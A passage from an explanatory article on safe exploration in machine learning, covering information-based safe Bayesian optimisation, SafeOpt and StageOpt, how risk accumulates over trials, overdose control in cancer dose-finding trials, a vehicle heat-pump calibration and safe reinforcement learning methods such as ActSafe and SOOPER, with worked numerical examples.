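It peaks at 0.69 nats when harm and safety are equally likely, and falls towards zero as the system becomes sure of either.

The information gain from measuring at x about the safety of z is then

I(x; z) = H[Ψ(z)] − E[H[Ψ(z)] after a measurement at x]

where E averages over the possible results. The action x has to be in the safe set, but z can be anywhere.

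This average has no exact formula. Bottero and colleagues get around this by replacing the entropy with a bell-shaped curve that nearly matches it:

H[Ψ(z)] ≈ ln 2 · exp(−c₁ r²)

Here r is μ(z)/σ(z), and c₁ is 1/(π ln 2), or about 0.459. For the arm's four speeds, the approximation is close:

| Speed | Probability of harm | Exact entropy (nats) | Approximation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00003 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
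| B | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| C | 0.067 | 0.245 | 0.247 |
| D | 0.31 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

With this curve the average can be calculated exactly. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* gives the result in a compact form:

I(x; z) ≈ ln 2 · [exp(−c₁r²) − √((1 − q)/(1 + c₂q)) · exp(−c₁r²/(1 + c₂q))]

The constant c₂ is 2c₁ − 1, or about −0.082. The quantity q is

q = ρ² · σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + σ_ν²)

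where ρ is the correlation between the margins at x and z. In words, q is the share of the variance at z that a measurement at x would remove. The gain rises with q, and it is zero when the two margins are uncorrelated or the measurement is pure noise.

Suppose the arm's margin at B has a correlation of 0.8 with the margin at D, while the margin at A has a correlation of only 0.3 with it. For a measurement at B,

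q = 0.64 × 0.36/0.61 = 0.378

and for a measurement at A,

q = 0.09 × 0.25/0.50 = 0.045

The ratio r for D is 0.5. With these numbers, the formula gives a gain of 0.125 nats for B and 0.013 for A. This makes B more than nine times as informative as A, compared with about 1.3 times by the earlier measure, which counted only information about a run's own speed.

A run at B would therefore reduce the entropy of D's safety from 0.618 to 0.493 nats on average, about the same reduction as going from 69 to 80 per cent confidence that D is safe. The actual change would depend on the result. A measured margin of 1.8 at B would lower D's probability of harm from 31 to 18 per cent, but a margin of 0.9 would raise it to 49 per cent, leaving the system less sure than before whether D was safe.

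The last step is to choose the z that matters. The system scores each permitted action by the most it could teach about any single action, and then tries the one with the highest score:

next action = the x in the safe set with the largest max over z of I(x; z)

For B, the gain is 0.125 nats about D, 0.055 about C (again with a correlation of 0.8) and 0.017 about B itself, so B's score is 0.125. A's score cannot exceed 0.076, even if its margin is perfectly correlated with C's, so the arm runs at B.

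According to the 2022 paper, taking the maximum over all z avoids the further approximations that an average would need, though averaging might seem more natural. The paper also argues that an action that teaches a lot about one z usually teaches a lot about its neighbours.

The score gives as much credit for showing that an action is dangerous as for showing that it is safe, although only the second would widen the safe set. The maximum also favours the most uncertain action over the one closest to passing. In the example, it picks out D, but a measured margin of 1.8 at B would admit C and leave D forbidden.

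Bottero and colleagues observe a related weakness. Once the safe set can grow no further, the method keeps measuring near its edge, where margins are close to zero, until it knows those margins very precisely, and only then turns to the interior. When the goal is to find the best setting, they therefore combine the method with Max-value Entropy Search. At each step, the system takes the measurement with the largest information gain about either safety or the best safe value. Both gains are in nats, but Bottero and colleagues warn that comparing them works best when performance and margin have similar scales.

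They also prove that exploration will not stop too early. If there are finitely many actions and the assumptions behind the confidence multiplier hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the safe set eventually includes every action reachable from the safe seed. To define "reachable", they start with the seed and suppose that the system knows the seed's margin to within a small error ε. They add every action that would then have to be safe under every model consistent with the true margins, and repeat the step with the larger set. A safe action that this procedure never adds can stay forbidden forever.

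### Testing the method

The 2022 paper compared the method with StageOpt, a variant of the SafeOpt algorithm that explores first and optimises afterwards. StageOpt measures the most uncertain action among those that might expand the safe set. To identify those actions, it needs a Lipschitz constant, an assumed limit on how fast the margin can change between actions.

The main test gave each method 100 trials on each of 100 artificial margin functions with two adjustable settings. The new method expanded the safe set at least as fast as every version of StageOpt tested, and StageOpt's speed depended heavily on the Lipschitz constant. But the new method did only about as well as a simple rule that identified promising actions from the Gaussian process without using that constant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping the Lipschitz constant when the noise is the same everywhere.

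In a second test, the margin was large on one side of the safe seed and shrank towards a small positive value on the other. StageOpt wasted trials on the obviously safe side when the constant was too low. When it was too high, StageOpt stopped making progress on the difficult side because it predicted that no action would expand the safe set.

The advantage of measuring information directly was clearer when the noise varied. Bottero and colleagues published an extended version of their work in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Its 2024 preprint describes a test with four and six settings, in which the noise variance was 0.05 in one half of the space and 0.5 in the other. If the margin's variance is 1, one measurement yields 1.52 nats about it in the quiet half and 0.55 in the noisy half. SafeOpt does not account for this difference and measured both halves about equally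 often. Over 30 runs, the information-based method found better safe settings in the same number of trials. The 2022 paper reported a similar advantage with nine and ten settings, averaged over 70 runs.

Bottero and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose controller had two adjustable settings. A combination of settings was unsafe if the pendulum ever swung faster than 0.5 radians per second. The method took its measurements near the edge of the safe set and eventually identified all the safe combinations. On a similar task, balancing a pole on a cart, it did about as well as StageOpt.

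In the 2022 test on 100 margin functions, violations of the safety limit averaged between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent for all the methods, each of which used a fixed confidence multiplier of 2. The functions came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the methods used as their model, so the results show how the methods perform when their assumptions are correct.

The 2024 preprint compares the new method with a search that had no danger test. It lists their violation rates as 0.001 and 0.379 per cent, respectively. With 5,000 trials per method, the smallest possible nonzero rate is 0.02 per cent, so the figures are probably fractions. On that reading, about 0.1 per cent of trials were unsafe for both the new method and SafeOpt, compared with 38 per cent for the unrestricted search. SafeOpt used the same danger test as the new method, so the two permitted the same actions but chose differently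 among them.

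## Combining the two scores and setting the threshold

Each candidate action now has an estimated probability of harm and an expected information gain, and the system has to use both numbers to choose an action. The robot arm has so far used a hard limit on danger. Designers can instead subtract a penalty for danger from the information gain, or divide one number by the other. The three rules can select different speeds even when there are only four to choose from.

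### Limits, penalties and ratios

A penalty rule picks the action with the highest value of

information gain − λ × probability of harm

Here λ is the amount of information, in nats, that would offset one certain harm. A ratio rule picks the action with the lowest probability of harm per nat of information. The table gives the scores for the arm's four speeds, calculated from unrounded values.

| Speed | Probability of harm | Information gain | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 100 | Harm per nat |
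|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00003 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.38 | −0.17 | 0.014 |
| C | 0.067 | 0.63 | 0.57 | −0.03 | −6.05 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −2.28 | −30.05 | 0.38 |

The hard limit with a confidence multiplier of 2 picks B. The penalty picks D when λ is below about 0.7, C when it is 1, B when it is 10 and A when it is 100. The ratio picks A.

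Under a penalty, enough information can outweigh any danger. With λ at 10, an action certain to cause harm would still score higher than B if it offered more than about 10.4 nats, roughly the information in the answers to fifteen evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. A better sensor can also change the choice without changing the danger. At λ = 4 the arm runs at B, but with a tenth of the sensor noise, every measurement would be more informative and the same rule would send the arm to C.

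A hard limit rules out such trades, but it ignores differences in danger below the threshold. A multiplier of 2 corresponds to a harm threshold of 2.3 per cent, so A and B both pass. The arm then runs at B, which is about 200 times as dangerous as A, to gain an extra 0.10 nats. Designers can reduce this problem by applying the limit first and then penalising the remaining options for danger. With λ at 20, the arm would run at A.

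Penalties can make sense when the designers care about the total harm over a long run. If they fix the expected number of harms and the gains from separate trials add up, applying the same penalty λ per expected harm in every round yields the most information for that total. Moving from A to B gains about 16 nats per additional expected harm, while moving from B to C gains only about 3, and a penalty takes this difference into account.

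λ is hard to choose. Designers may be able to say they will accept one harm in 10,000 trials, but few could say how many nats a broken arm is worth. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, raise a similar objection to an earlier method that added a danger term to the reward. It is hard to tell how much each term contributes to the combined signal, so the system may break the safety limit before it learns which actions are unsafe.

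The ratio looks cautious on these numbers, but it has two faults. First, it sets no upper limit on danger, so if only C and D were available, the arm would choose C, which has a 6.7 per cent probability of harm. Second, it can lead the arm to keep repeating A and never try anything else. If a run at A gives the expected margin of 2.0, the gain from another run falls from 0.35 to 0.20 nats, but the estimated probability of harm falls proportionally much further, from 3 in 100,000 to about 8 in a billion, so A's ratio improves with every repeat.

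### SafeOpt and StageOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and three colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a hard limit and aims to find the best safe action. It measures only actions that could enlarge the safe set or help identify the best action in it, so it doesn't always pick the most uncertain action that passes the limit. In the original version, a single function measures both performance and safety. Each round has six steps.

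1. Calculate an interval for every action, from β standard deviations below the mean to β above it. Keep only the part that overlaps with the action's intervals from earlier rounds. Call the lower end l(x), the upper end u(x) and the width w(x).
2. Update the safe set. An action x′ belongs to it if some action x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. Here d is the distance between the two actions and L is the Lipschitz constant.
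3. Find the expanders, the safe actions that might enlarge the set. These satisfy u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for at least one action x′ outside it.
4. Find the potential maximisers, the safe actions that might be best. These are the ones whose upper end u(x) is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set.
5. Among the expanders and potential maximisers, try the action with the widest interval.
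6. Add the result to the data and repeat.

The algorithm can stop once the widest interval among these actions is narrower than a chosen error ε. It then returns the safe action whose interval has the highest lower bound.

Suppose the designers of the robot arm want the speed with the least overshoot, so the margin also measures performance. Suppose also that neighbouring speeds are one step apart and that the margin can change by at most 1 centimetre per step. With a multiplier of 2, the interval for A runs from 1.0 to 3.0 and the interval for B from 0.3 to 2.7. A's lower end is just high enough to certify B, since 1.0 − 1 = 0, but not C, which is two steps away. Both A and B are expanders, and either could be best because B's upper end is above A's lower end. The arm runs at B because B has the wider interval, 2.4 against 2.0.

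The Lipschitz test can be stricter than the test in the earlier sections. After a measured margin of 1.8 at B, B's lower end rises to 0.91, which is not quite enough to certify C because 0.91 − 1 is below zero. But C's mean minus two standard deviations is now 0.13, so C would pass using the Gaussian process alone. Sui and colleagues also describe a version that accepts an action if it passes either test. This version expands faster and depends less on the choice of L.

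A simpler rule, which always tries the safe action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, did worse on average than SafeOpt in tests on 100 randomly generated functions, with 100 starting points per function and 100 rounds per run. It did worse because it sometimes ignored poorly performing actions at the edge of the safe set, even when better actions lay beyond them. SafeOpt measures such actions because they are expanders.

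In another test, the algorithms recommended films from a database of real ratings, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average for all ratings. For one user, all three algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given five stars. The algorithm with no safety rule made an unsafe recommendation on its fourth try, while the first four recommendations from SafeOpt and the simpler safe rule were all safe.

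Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to robots whose performance and safety depend on different functions. Their version takes the widest interval across all the functions, so it has to compare intervals measured in different units. For example, it might compare an interval of 5 degrees of temperature with one of 2 newtons of gripping force, though neither is meaningfully wider than the other.

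StageOpt avoids the comparison because it finishes expanding the safe set before it looks for the best action. In the second stage, it tries the safe action with the highest mean performance plus β standard deviations (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*). In a medical trial, doctors could therefore ask a patient only about comfort during the first stage and measure benefit later.

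On artificial problems, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good actions sooner. Sui and colleagues also used it to choose patterns of electrical spinal cord stimulation for one paralysed patient, who took part in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. After about 400 rounds, the results were clearly better than those of the physicians' best pattern. The algorithm tried no unsafe patterns. Even if the trials had been independent and equally risky, 564 trials without harm would rule out only harm rates above about 0.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

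### How risk adds up

A small probability of harm per trial can become a large one over a whole run. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of harm, then

probability of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability of harm per trial | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (the arm's harm threshold) | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.62% (speed B) | 6.0% | 46% | 99.8% |
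| 0.003% (speed A) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A system that made 100 independent trials, each as risky as B, would have a 46 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. A harm threshold that seems strict for one action can therefore be far too loose for a system that takes many.

Designers can calculate the limit for each trial from the risk they will accept over the whole run. If they accept a probability δ of any harm over T trials, they can limit the probability of harm in each trial to δ/T. For a 1 per cent risk over 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.00001 per trial. The trials need not be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

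This limit gives a confidence multiplier of 4.26, and none of the arm's four speeds passes. Even A's bound is −0.13. If the designers declare A a safe seed, one run there with a margin near 2.0 is enough for A to pass. B is harder to admit because only runs at A give information about it. If B's predicted margin stays at 1.5 and its correlation with A is below 0.81, no number of runs at A will make B pass.

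The designers can also divide the risk unevenly, by treating the 1 per cent as a budget and deducting the estimated danger of each trial. A run at B uses 0.62 percentage points and leaves 0.38, but its result can lower the estimated danger of later runs. If the measured margin is 1.8, B's probability of harm falls to about 0.0006 per cent, so further runs there use almost none of the budget. C would still use 1.4 percentage points, more than the arm has left. If the estimates are correct, the total risk stays within 1 per cent even though each choice depends on earlier results.

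### One guarantee for the whole run

The 46 per cent figure applies to 100 different actions with unrelated margins. For 100 runs at B, the chance of at least one harm stays at 0.62 per cent, because the true margin at B is fixed but unknown to the system. The runs are all safe if that margin is above zero and all harmful if it is below. The expected number of harms is 0.62 for either set of 100, unless someone stops the arm after the first harm.

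SafeOpt has the same kind of whole-run guarantee as the method of Bottero and colleagues, under similar assumptions. Every trial is safe as long as the true function stays inside the intervals, so individual trials add no separate risk.

The guarantee still has to allow for more data as the run goes on, but the number of trials affects the multiplier only through γ, the most information that the measurements could provide. In the earlier example, where γ = 2 and δ = 1 per cent, the multiplier was 3.95. Doubling γ to 4 would raise it to 4.19. For many common covariance functions, γ grows more slowly than the number of trials because later measurements partly repeat what earlier ones have shown. Reducing the failure probability δ to 0.1 per cent, with γ still at 2, would raise the multiplier only to 4.23.

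Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with a method that limits the risk of each step separately. To match a failure probability of 10 per cent over 100 steps, they allowed that method a risk of only 0.1 per cent per step. It became so cautious that it failed to find the best action.

A whole-run guarantee with a failure probability of 1 per cent means that there is up to a 1 per cent chance that the intervals are wrong somewhere. If they are, the guarantee places no limit on the number of harmful trials, so the 1 per cent is not a cap on the share of trials that may be harmful. The theoretical multipliers can also be so large that exploration stops. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that all the implementations they knew of used simpler rules that lose the guarantee.

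### Overdose control in cancer trials

Doctors set an explicit harm threshold when they first test a cancer drug on patients. They use these phase I trials to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients, often about a third, suffers serious side effects. Any higher dose counts as an overdose. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed a method called escalation with overdose control in 1998, and *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) explains how it works.

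After each patient, a model updates the probabilities of different values for the maximum tolerated dose. The next patient receives the dose x for which

P(maximum tolerated dose < x | data so far) = α

where α is the tolerated probability of overdosing. If α is 0.25, doctors accept a one in four chance that the dose is too high. This does not mean that one patient in four will suffer serious side effects. The share of patients who suffer them at the maximum tolerated dose is a separate number, and doctors set it lower when the side effects are life-threatening.

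The rule's limit is mathematically equivalent to a penalty on dosing errors. The same dose minimises the expected loss if an overdose is treated as (1 − α)/α times as bad as an underdose of the same size. With α at 0.25, exceeding the right dose by 10 milligrams is three times as bad as falling short by 10. Doctors can therefore choose α by asking how much worse an overdose would be, which may be easier than choosing a probability directly. This rule sets the dose as close to the maximum tolerated dose as the limit allows, rather than at the most informative level as the arm's rule would, because underdosing also harms patients with advanced cancer.

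Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of the drug R115777 that began in 1999. The model initially assigned equal probability to every maximum tolerated dose from 60 to 600 milligrams per square metre of body surface. With α at 0.3, the formula would have given a first dose of 222, but the trial began at 60, which the clinician judged safe. The designers then raised α in small steps to 0.5. After 33 patients, the calculated dose for the next patient was 328, and the 95 per cent interval for the maximum tolerated dose still ran from 160.5 to 536.1.

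α starts low because early uncertainty is wide, so a dose that turns out to be too high may be far too high. Later errors are likely to be smaller. In simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih, which the review summarises, raising α during the trial generally led to the right dose faster than keeping it fixed. Both versions gave fewer patients an overdose than the continual reassessment method, a widely used alternative. SafeOpt's multiplier becomes more cautious instead, growing with the data because its guarantee has to cover every round.

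Several trials have limited the probability of overdose to 25 per cent. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes one that tested ceritinib, mainly in patients with a form of lung cancer. Each new patient received the largest dose that had less than a 25 per cent probability of carrying a risk of serious side effects above 33 per cent. The trial settled on 750 milligrams, for which this probability was 7.3 per cent. More recently, *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437* applied the same limit to an experimental drug for breast, ovarian and endometrial cancer.

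Such a high limit makes more sense given how few patients there are. In *First-in-human phase I study to evaluate safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, pharmacodynamics, immunogenicity*, a trial of another cancer drug that also used overdose control, 37 patients received six doses, and the four lowest doses had only three or four patients each. Suppose doctors considered one dose by itself and initially treated every risk of serious side effects from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n patients with no serious side effects, the probability that the risk exceeds a third would be (2/3)ⁿ⁺¹. This is 30 per cent after two patients and 20 per cent after three, so three patients would be enough to meet a 25 per cent limit. A 1 per cent limit would require eleven patients without serious side effects. Actual trials need fewer patients at each dose because their models also use data from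 the other doses.

### Calibrating a vehicle's heat pump

Garg and colleagues combined the two scores differently. They wanted to find the most efficient setting for the heat pump that cools an electric vehicle's cabin. The setting is a target for how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. If the target is too high, the pressure after the compressor exceeds the allowed 21 bar, so the safety margin is 21 bar minus the measured pressure.

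In their method, information determines where to go and danger determines how far. A Gaussian process predicts the performance of each setting, a combined measure of efficiency and how well the pump meets the cooling demand. The system considers settings that might compete with the best one found so far and picks the one with the most uncertain performance. If this setting lies within the range already considered safe, the system tries it. If it lies beyond, the system takes only a small step towards it:

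step = ε / b

Here ε is a constant the engineers choose, and b is a barrier value that rises steeply as the margin shrinks. In the simulation, ε was 30 and exploration stopped when b reached 170, where a step would be about 0.18 °C. The engineers set this stopping point 1 bar below the pressure limit.

The method relies on a safe starting setting, a measurable pressure, and the assumption that pressure rises or falls steadily with the setting. It doesn't calculate a probability of harm. The engineers used trial and error to choose the constants that shape the barrier. A step that is too large can push the pressure past its limit.

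In the simulation, Garg and colleagues compared their method with random exploration and with a method that always tried the most uncertain setting. Neither alternative had a safety rule, and both searched the full range from 3 to 40 °C, including the unsafe settings of 25 °C and above.

| Method | Experiments | Total time | Stayed within the pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 18 | 1.5 hours | yes |
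| Random | 25 | 2.08 hours | no |
| Most uncertain setting | 22 | 1.83 hours | no |

The new method took 28 per cent less time than random exploration and 18 per cent less than the other alternative. Some of the saving probably came from not searching the unsafe part of the range. The comparison covers only one set of operating conditions. The true optimum of 24 °C was inside the 1-bar safety buffer and therefore excluded, so the method settled on 23.7 °C, with a performance loss of about 0.1 per cent.

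The team then ran the method on a real vehicle in a climate chamber, with the air at 35 °C. With the 21-bar limit, the method tried eight settings and chose 15.3 °C; the true optimum was 14.4 °C. With a stricter limit of 19 bar, it explored less and chose 14.8 °C. In both tests, performance was within 2 per cent of the maximum and the pressure stayed within the limit. These tests were less demanding of the danger rule than the simulation, because the best setting was at least 6.8 °C away from any unsafe one.

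## Actions whose harm comes later

The robot arm completes each swing before it chooses the next speed, so any harm from a speed happens straight away. A cart, a helicopter or a planetary rover has to choose its next action from wherever the last one left it. An action that does no immediate damage can still leave it in a state where harm is unavoidable.

One test task in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* involves a body moving along a line, such as a cart on a track. The track ends at position 20. At each step the cart's position changes by its current speed, and the controller can raise or lower that speed by up to 2. Suppose the cart is at position 0 with a speed of 6. If it holds that speed for one step and then brakes, it stops at 18. If it speeds up by 2 instead, it reaches position 6 at a speed of 8, with 14 units of track ahead. A danger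 test based only on the next position would show a comfortable margin. But even with full braking, the cart then moves to 14, 20 and 24. It leaves the track four steps after the mistake, but braking could not have prevented this after the first step.

The safety critics described earlier estimate the danger of a whole run, but they learn to do so from runs that failed. Other methods plan ahead with a learned model of the dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows from each state and action.

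### Staying unharmed and getting back

In one sense, a state is safe if the system can avoid harm from there indefinitely. The equilibrium paper formalizes this with a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs that meets two conditions. Every state in the zone satisfies the safety limit, and every next state that is possible under the model has at least one action in the zone. A system that stays in such a zone always has a permitted next move. The cart at position 6 with a speed of 8 is outside every feasible zone because all of its possible futures leave the track.

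A place can also be safe in the stronger sense that the system can get back from it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of skiers who avoid a slope into a valley with no lift. A skier at the bottom may never be hurt, but cannot ski again that day. Likewise, a rover in a crater it cannot climb out of can learn nothing more about the rest of the planet.

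Most theory of exploration assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means that the learner can reach any state from any other. This is one form of the assumption Liaw and Plaut pointed out, that a learner can recover from any mistake. It allows the learner to favour whatever it has visited least. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They also consider it too strict to require certain return, because some unlucky sequence of events could nearly always wreck the machine. They therefore require that the learner be able to return with a probability the designers choose.

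### A required chance of return

Their definition concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. Suppose an agent leaves home under some exploration policy, and a recall order arrives at an unknown time, perhaps because fuel is running low. The exploration policy is safe if there is a return policy for which

average chance of getting home from wherever the recall finds the agent ≥ required level

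The average covers the possible recall times, chance events and all models of the environment the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. In the experiments, the recall came after an average of about 100 steps in small grid worlds and about 1,000 on a map of Mars.

The return policy has to be the same for every possible model. Suppose the way back leads through either an upper or a lower passage, with equal probability, and the other passage is a trap. A way back certainly exists, but whichever passage the agent chooses, it has only a 50% chance of returning. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe actions is not enough, because whether an action is safe can depend on what the agent does next. In one of their examples, the same first action in the same state begins both an acceptable policy and a policy that is certain to end in a trap.

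Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a maze. The way home leads through a row of gates with three doors each. Each door opens only if some unknown yes-or-no fact has the right answer, and the same answer can open a door at one gate and close a door at another. A way home is possible only if some combination of answers opens at least one door at every gate, which is also the condition for the puzzle to have a solution. With 30 facts, there are about a billion combinations.

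Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. Any policy that meets the stricter condition also meets the original, but some safe policies fail the stricter one. The method merges the possible models into one average model and subtracts a penalty wherever they disagree.

A small grid world shows what the penalty does. Each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. It sees the heights of the squares around it. Moving East would open up many unseen squares, but the way back crosses a square whose height the agent does not know. One of the five equally likely heights would block the path, so moving East is safe with probability 0.8.

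The average model alone gets this wrong. It treats each attempt to climb as having a fresh 0.8 chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying is bound to get home. If v is the chance of return, then

v = 0.8 + 0.2v, so v = 1

In reality the height is fixed, and if the first attempt fails, all later ones will too. For a move that succeeds with probability p under the agent's beliefs, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which here is 0.32. Each attempt now counts for less:

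v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, so v = 0.6

The method estimates the chance of failure at 0.4, twice the true chance of 0.2. A designer who required a 0.7 chance of return from that square would therefore rule out a move that meets the requirement, because the method estimates the chance of return at 0.6 when it is 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two. In their demonstration, an agent with a required chance of return of 1 stayed away from the East, despite the much larger exploration bonuses there, while an agent with a lower requirement went there.

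The algorithm makes each decision in two stages. First it finds the best return policy and calculates v for every state. Then it considers only the exploration policies whose average v meets the required level after a further penalty for uncertainty on the way out, and looks for the one with the highest reward plus exploration bonus. The bonus can be any standard one. In the grid worlds it was proportional to the number of unseen squares a move would reveal. If the best policy mixes several actions at random, the agent takes the safest one. It then updates its beliefs and plans again.

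The larger test simulated a rover on a real piece of Martian terrain, 2 kilometres by 1, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5, so in one move it could drop 20 metres but climb less than 2. Its bonus approximated the information it would gain about the heights around it. The results after 15,000 steps were as follows.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy of the height map | Planning time per step (seconds) |
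|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did just as badly, even with a required safety level of 0.98. On this terrain, caution helped the rover learn, but only up to a point. Loosening the requirement from 0.98 to 0.70 let it learn nearly five times as much.

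The required level of 0.98 applies to each plan separately rather than to the whole journey, because the algorithm treats the agent's current position as home each time it plans. The paper does not prove an upper limit on the probability that the rover gets stuck at some point in 15,000 steps.

### Optimistic about learning, pessimistic about harm

More recent methods keep a set of models that fit the data. They judge a policy's safety by the model that predicts the most harm, and its potential information gain or reward by the model that predicts the most benefit. Suppose three models remain plausible and the designers allow 25 units of harm per run. If the models predict 10, 18 and 30 units for a policy, the system rejects it, although the average is only 19.3. A policy with predictions of 8, 12 and 20 passes, and the system then scores it by the highest of the three forecasts of its information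 gain.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) applies this to robots that learn in episodes and return to the starting point after each one.

1. Use all the data so far to find the range of plausible dynamics, normally the Gaussian process mean plus or minus β standard deviations.
2. Calculate the highest expected cost that any plausible model predicts for each policy, and use it to decide which policies belong to the safe set.
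3. Among the safe policies, pick the one whose path would pass through the most uncertain states and actions, according to the most favourable plausible model.
4. Run it for one episode, add the data and repeat.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, switch to the policy that earns the most reward within the budget.

Step 3 targets uncertainty about the dynamics in general rather than about the safety of particular forbidden policies. It still enlarges the safe set, because narrowing the range of plausible models lowers the worst-case harm predicted for untried policies.

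The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It also shows that after finitely many episodes, the algorithm comes within a chosen error ε of the best policy it could safely reach. That number may be enormous. The bound on it contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

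Like the method of Bottero and colleagues, ActSafe needs a safe seed, here a set of policies, and a covariance function that suits what it is learning. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, and costs and dynamics that change smoothly. The cost of each state and action must be known in advance, so ActSafe only has to learn where actions lead.

In the version that As and colleagues analyse, a new policy joins the safe set only if it is close to one already in it. The rule takes the worst-case forecast of the known policy's cost and adds the most that the difference between the two policies could increase it. This allowance is very large. For example, an episode of 100 steps with a cost of up to 1 per step can have a total cost of at most 100. If the two policies' actions differ enough to shift each next state by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation, one term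 in the allowance is already 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100. The practical version drops this rule and checks directly whether the new policy stays within the budget under the worst plausible model. That check is still sound if the true dynamics are among the plausible models.

The first experiments used Gaussian processes on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, with ten episodes each. On the pendulum, any angular speed above 6 counted as unsafe. ActSafe did nothing unsafe on either task while it learned. A version that used only the mean prediction broke the safety limits, and so did OPAX, an earlier method that seeks out uncertainty with no safety rule. Because it was more cautious, ActSafe reached a lower final reward than either.

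As and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks that learned from camera images. In three simulated tasks, a robot had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, with a safety budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They compared ActSafe with LAMBDA, CPO and BSRP-Lag, three other methods designed to stay within such a budget. ActSafe exceeded the budget much less than the others and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The paper plots these results but does not count the violations. In harder versions of the tasks, where the robot earned a reward only near success, ActSafe went over budget once in the goal task. It earned far more reward than a version that optimized for reward without seeking information.

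Such a budget limits average cost, which is weaker than limiting the probability of a disaster. If 99 of 100 episodes each have a cost of 10 and the other has a cost of 1,000, the average is 19.9, so the policy is within a budget of 25.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

ActSafe judges a whole policy before the episode starts. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, also checks each action during the episode, so it can start policies that it would be unable to approve in full. The older, cautious policy that takes over can come from a simulator or from recorded data. In symbols, the new policy stays in control at step t only while

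cost so far + γᵗ × Q < d

d is the budget, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. Q is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the proposed action now and following the cautious policy from then on. Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2 and γᵗ is 0.9. If Q is 3, the total is 4.7 and the agent takes the proposed action. If Q is 3.5, the total is 5.15 and the agent switches to the cautious policy.

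This serves the same purpose as Moldovan and Abbeel's return policy. The agent must always be able to hand over control without exceeding the remaining budget, but it doesn't have to be able to return home.

SOOPER forecasts Q using the model's mean prediction and adds a penalty to the cost of each step, equal to a weight λ times the model's uncertainty there, so it doesn't have to search for the worst plausible model. It trains the new policy in runs simulated with the same model. Each run ends where the cautious policy would take over in reality, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely do better. The same objective includes a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so SOOPER, unlike ActSafe, has no separate exploration phase.

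Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER has the same safety guarantee as ActSafe. Their second theorem limits regret, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. Regret grows no faster than √N multiplied by the 7/2 power of the most information that the data could provide. If that information stayed constant, the limit would be only 10 times as high for 100 times as many episodes, so the limit on average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. In practice the information grows with the data, and the theorem guarantees a falling average only if this growth is slower than roughly the seventh root of N. ActSafe has no such guarantee for its exploration phase, when its performance can be arbitrarily poor.

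Most of the assumptions match ActSafe's, but the safe seed is now the cautious policy, which must stay within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

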